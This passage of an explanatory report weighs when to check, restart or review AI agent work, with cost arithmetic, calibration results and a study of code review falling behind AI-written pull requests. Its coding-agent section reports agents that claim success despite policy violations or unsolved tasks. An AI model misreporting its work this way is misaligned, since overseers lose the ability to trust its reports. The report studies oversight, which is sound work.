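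The error's location can also matter after the result has been replaced. If another document reused the $317 lodging price, redoing the itinerary wouldn't correct that document. To prevent a repeat, a developer needs to know that the agent guessed the unit, but may not need to know the exact step. Someone deciding who is responsible may need to know whether the error came from the listing, the request or the agent, and they need the original record to show it.

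Starting again usually takes less work than checking further when the session was short, it had no effects outside the system, and nobody needs an explanation. Li and colleagues compared two ways of responding to a web research agent's low confidence. One made the agent stop and reconsider during the session. The other let it finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started it again and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong. Starting again gave higher accuracy in a similar number of steps, for both models and all three question sets tested.

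Longer projects can return to an earlier stage without starting over. *Argus* (2026), a report by the developers of a system for long research projects, describes six paper-writing projects with 254 units of work and 16 returns to an earlier stage. The system recorded failed approaches so that later work could avoid them. The report doesn't compare these returns with starting over.

### A short answer, a long report and a large code change

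For a short factual answer, opening the source or asking again is nearly always quicker than searching the model's reasoning for an error. Suppose the answer is 95% likely to be right, a mistake would waste 30 minutes, and checking the source would catch 90% of mistakes. Checking then saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 30 = 1.35 minutes on average, so a one-minute check is barely worth doing. If a mistake would waste only 10 minutes, the check takes longer than it saves on average, and it makes more sense to accept the answer.

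Some models are good at judging their own short answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two models gave better probability estimates than the human tester, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. An outside check can still be a better guide. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the share of a model's claims that passed an external verifier had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the model's stated confidence (lower is better).

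A user can check some claims in a long research report and accept others. Sánchez's results suggest starting with claims that combine several documents. When irrelevant documents were present, the six models correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that needed five. Sánchez recommends giving each claim a "receipt", a link to the exact evidence that another person can open and check. If the main conclusion fails its check, the user can have the agent redo the research and keep the parts that passed.

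Developers reviewing a large code change can start with the checks that take the least effort. They can run the tests, then have a separate session look for bugs, and save their own time for what software can't judge. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working with business software. Faulty code produced error messages, but poor decisions and violations of company policy often didn't, and the agent almost always reported success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes results in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

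Argus, a system that includes a reviewing agent, solved about 78% of a set of software repair tasks, compared with 59% for a simpler system. It used 41% more tokens (the units of text that models process) overall, or about 7% more per solved task. The two systems differed in many ways, so the reviewer may not be the cause of the improvement. The reviewer held back 43 repairs, and 34 of them later passed the official tests, but some of those might have passed without further work.

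### More work than people can review

A check that is worthwhile on its own may be a poor use of time when reviewers can't check everything. A one-hour check that saves 2 hours is worse than five 12-minute checks that save 36 minutes each, or 3 hours in total.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

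| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If reviewers approve changes without reading them, α and β both approach 1, and approval is no evidence that a change is correct. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. The lost reviews may have caught little, or the automated reviews may have replaced them. Losing them may also have caused harm that didn't lead to reversals, and the data didn't cover defects, outages or how hard the code is to maintain.

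Open-source projects show a less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that regular contributors to AI research software submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. A few people who submit a lot of AI-assisted code may account for much of the gap.

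*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some developers who see human review as the bottleneck and others who want people involved at every step. The company StrongDM has told its agents that people must not review code.

### Stakes, uncertainty or reversibility

Reviewers could prioritize the results that have the highest stakes, are most likely to be wrong, or have effects that are hardest to undo. The savings formula includes all three, since *L* is the loss from a mistake, 1 − *p* is the chance of one, and being able to undo a mistake reduces *L*. There is still disagreement about which of these factors people can estimate well enough to use.

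Users often know the stakes better than a model does, but stakes don't help them choose what to check when everything they review is important. Uncertainty would help them find likely errors, but a rule that works with Fable's ratings may miss most of Sol's errors. Reversibility is easier for software to judge. For example, Claude Code's automatic check blocks destructive commands. Jarmak takes a related approach, expanding agents' authority one type of action at a time but always requiring approval for some actions.

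A reversible mistake is quick to fix only if someone notices it in time. Suppose a mistake takes one hour to undo if someone notices it in time, and wastes 20 hours otherwise. If people notice 90% of mistakes in time, the average loss is 2.9 hours, and the check in the first example is worth less than two minutes. If they notice only half, the average loss is 10.5 hours and the check is worth nearly an hour. A false premise such as the lodging price is easy to correct but also easy to miss, so people who decide what to check by reversibility alone would give it too little attention.

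To compare the three rules, a company could assign results to them at random and give each rule the same number of review hours. It would also need to audit a random sample of results thoroughly, including some that nobody had reviewed, because it would otherwise miss errors that got through. The fairest measure would be the total hours lost to mistakes, reviews and redone work. Detecting a fall in serious errors from 5% to 3% would take about 1,500 audited results for each rule. The best rule may depend on the model, so a company that changed models might have to repeat part of the test.
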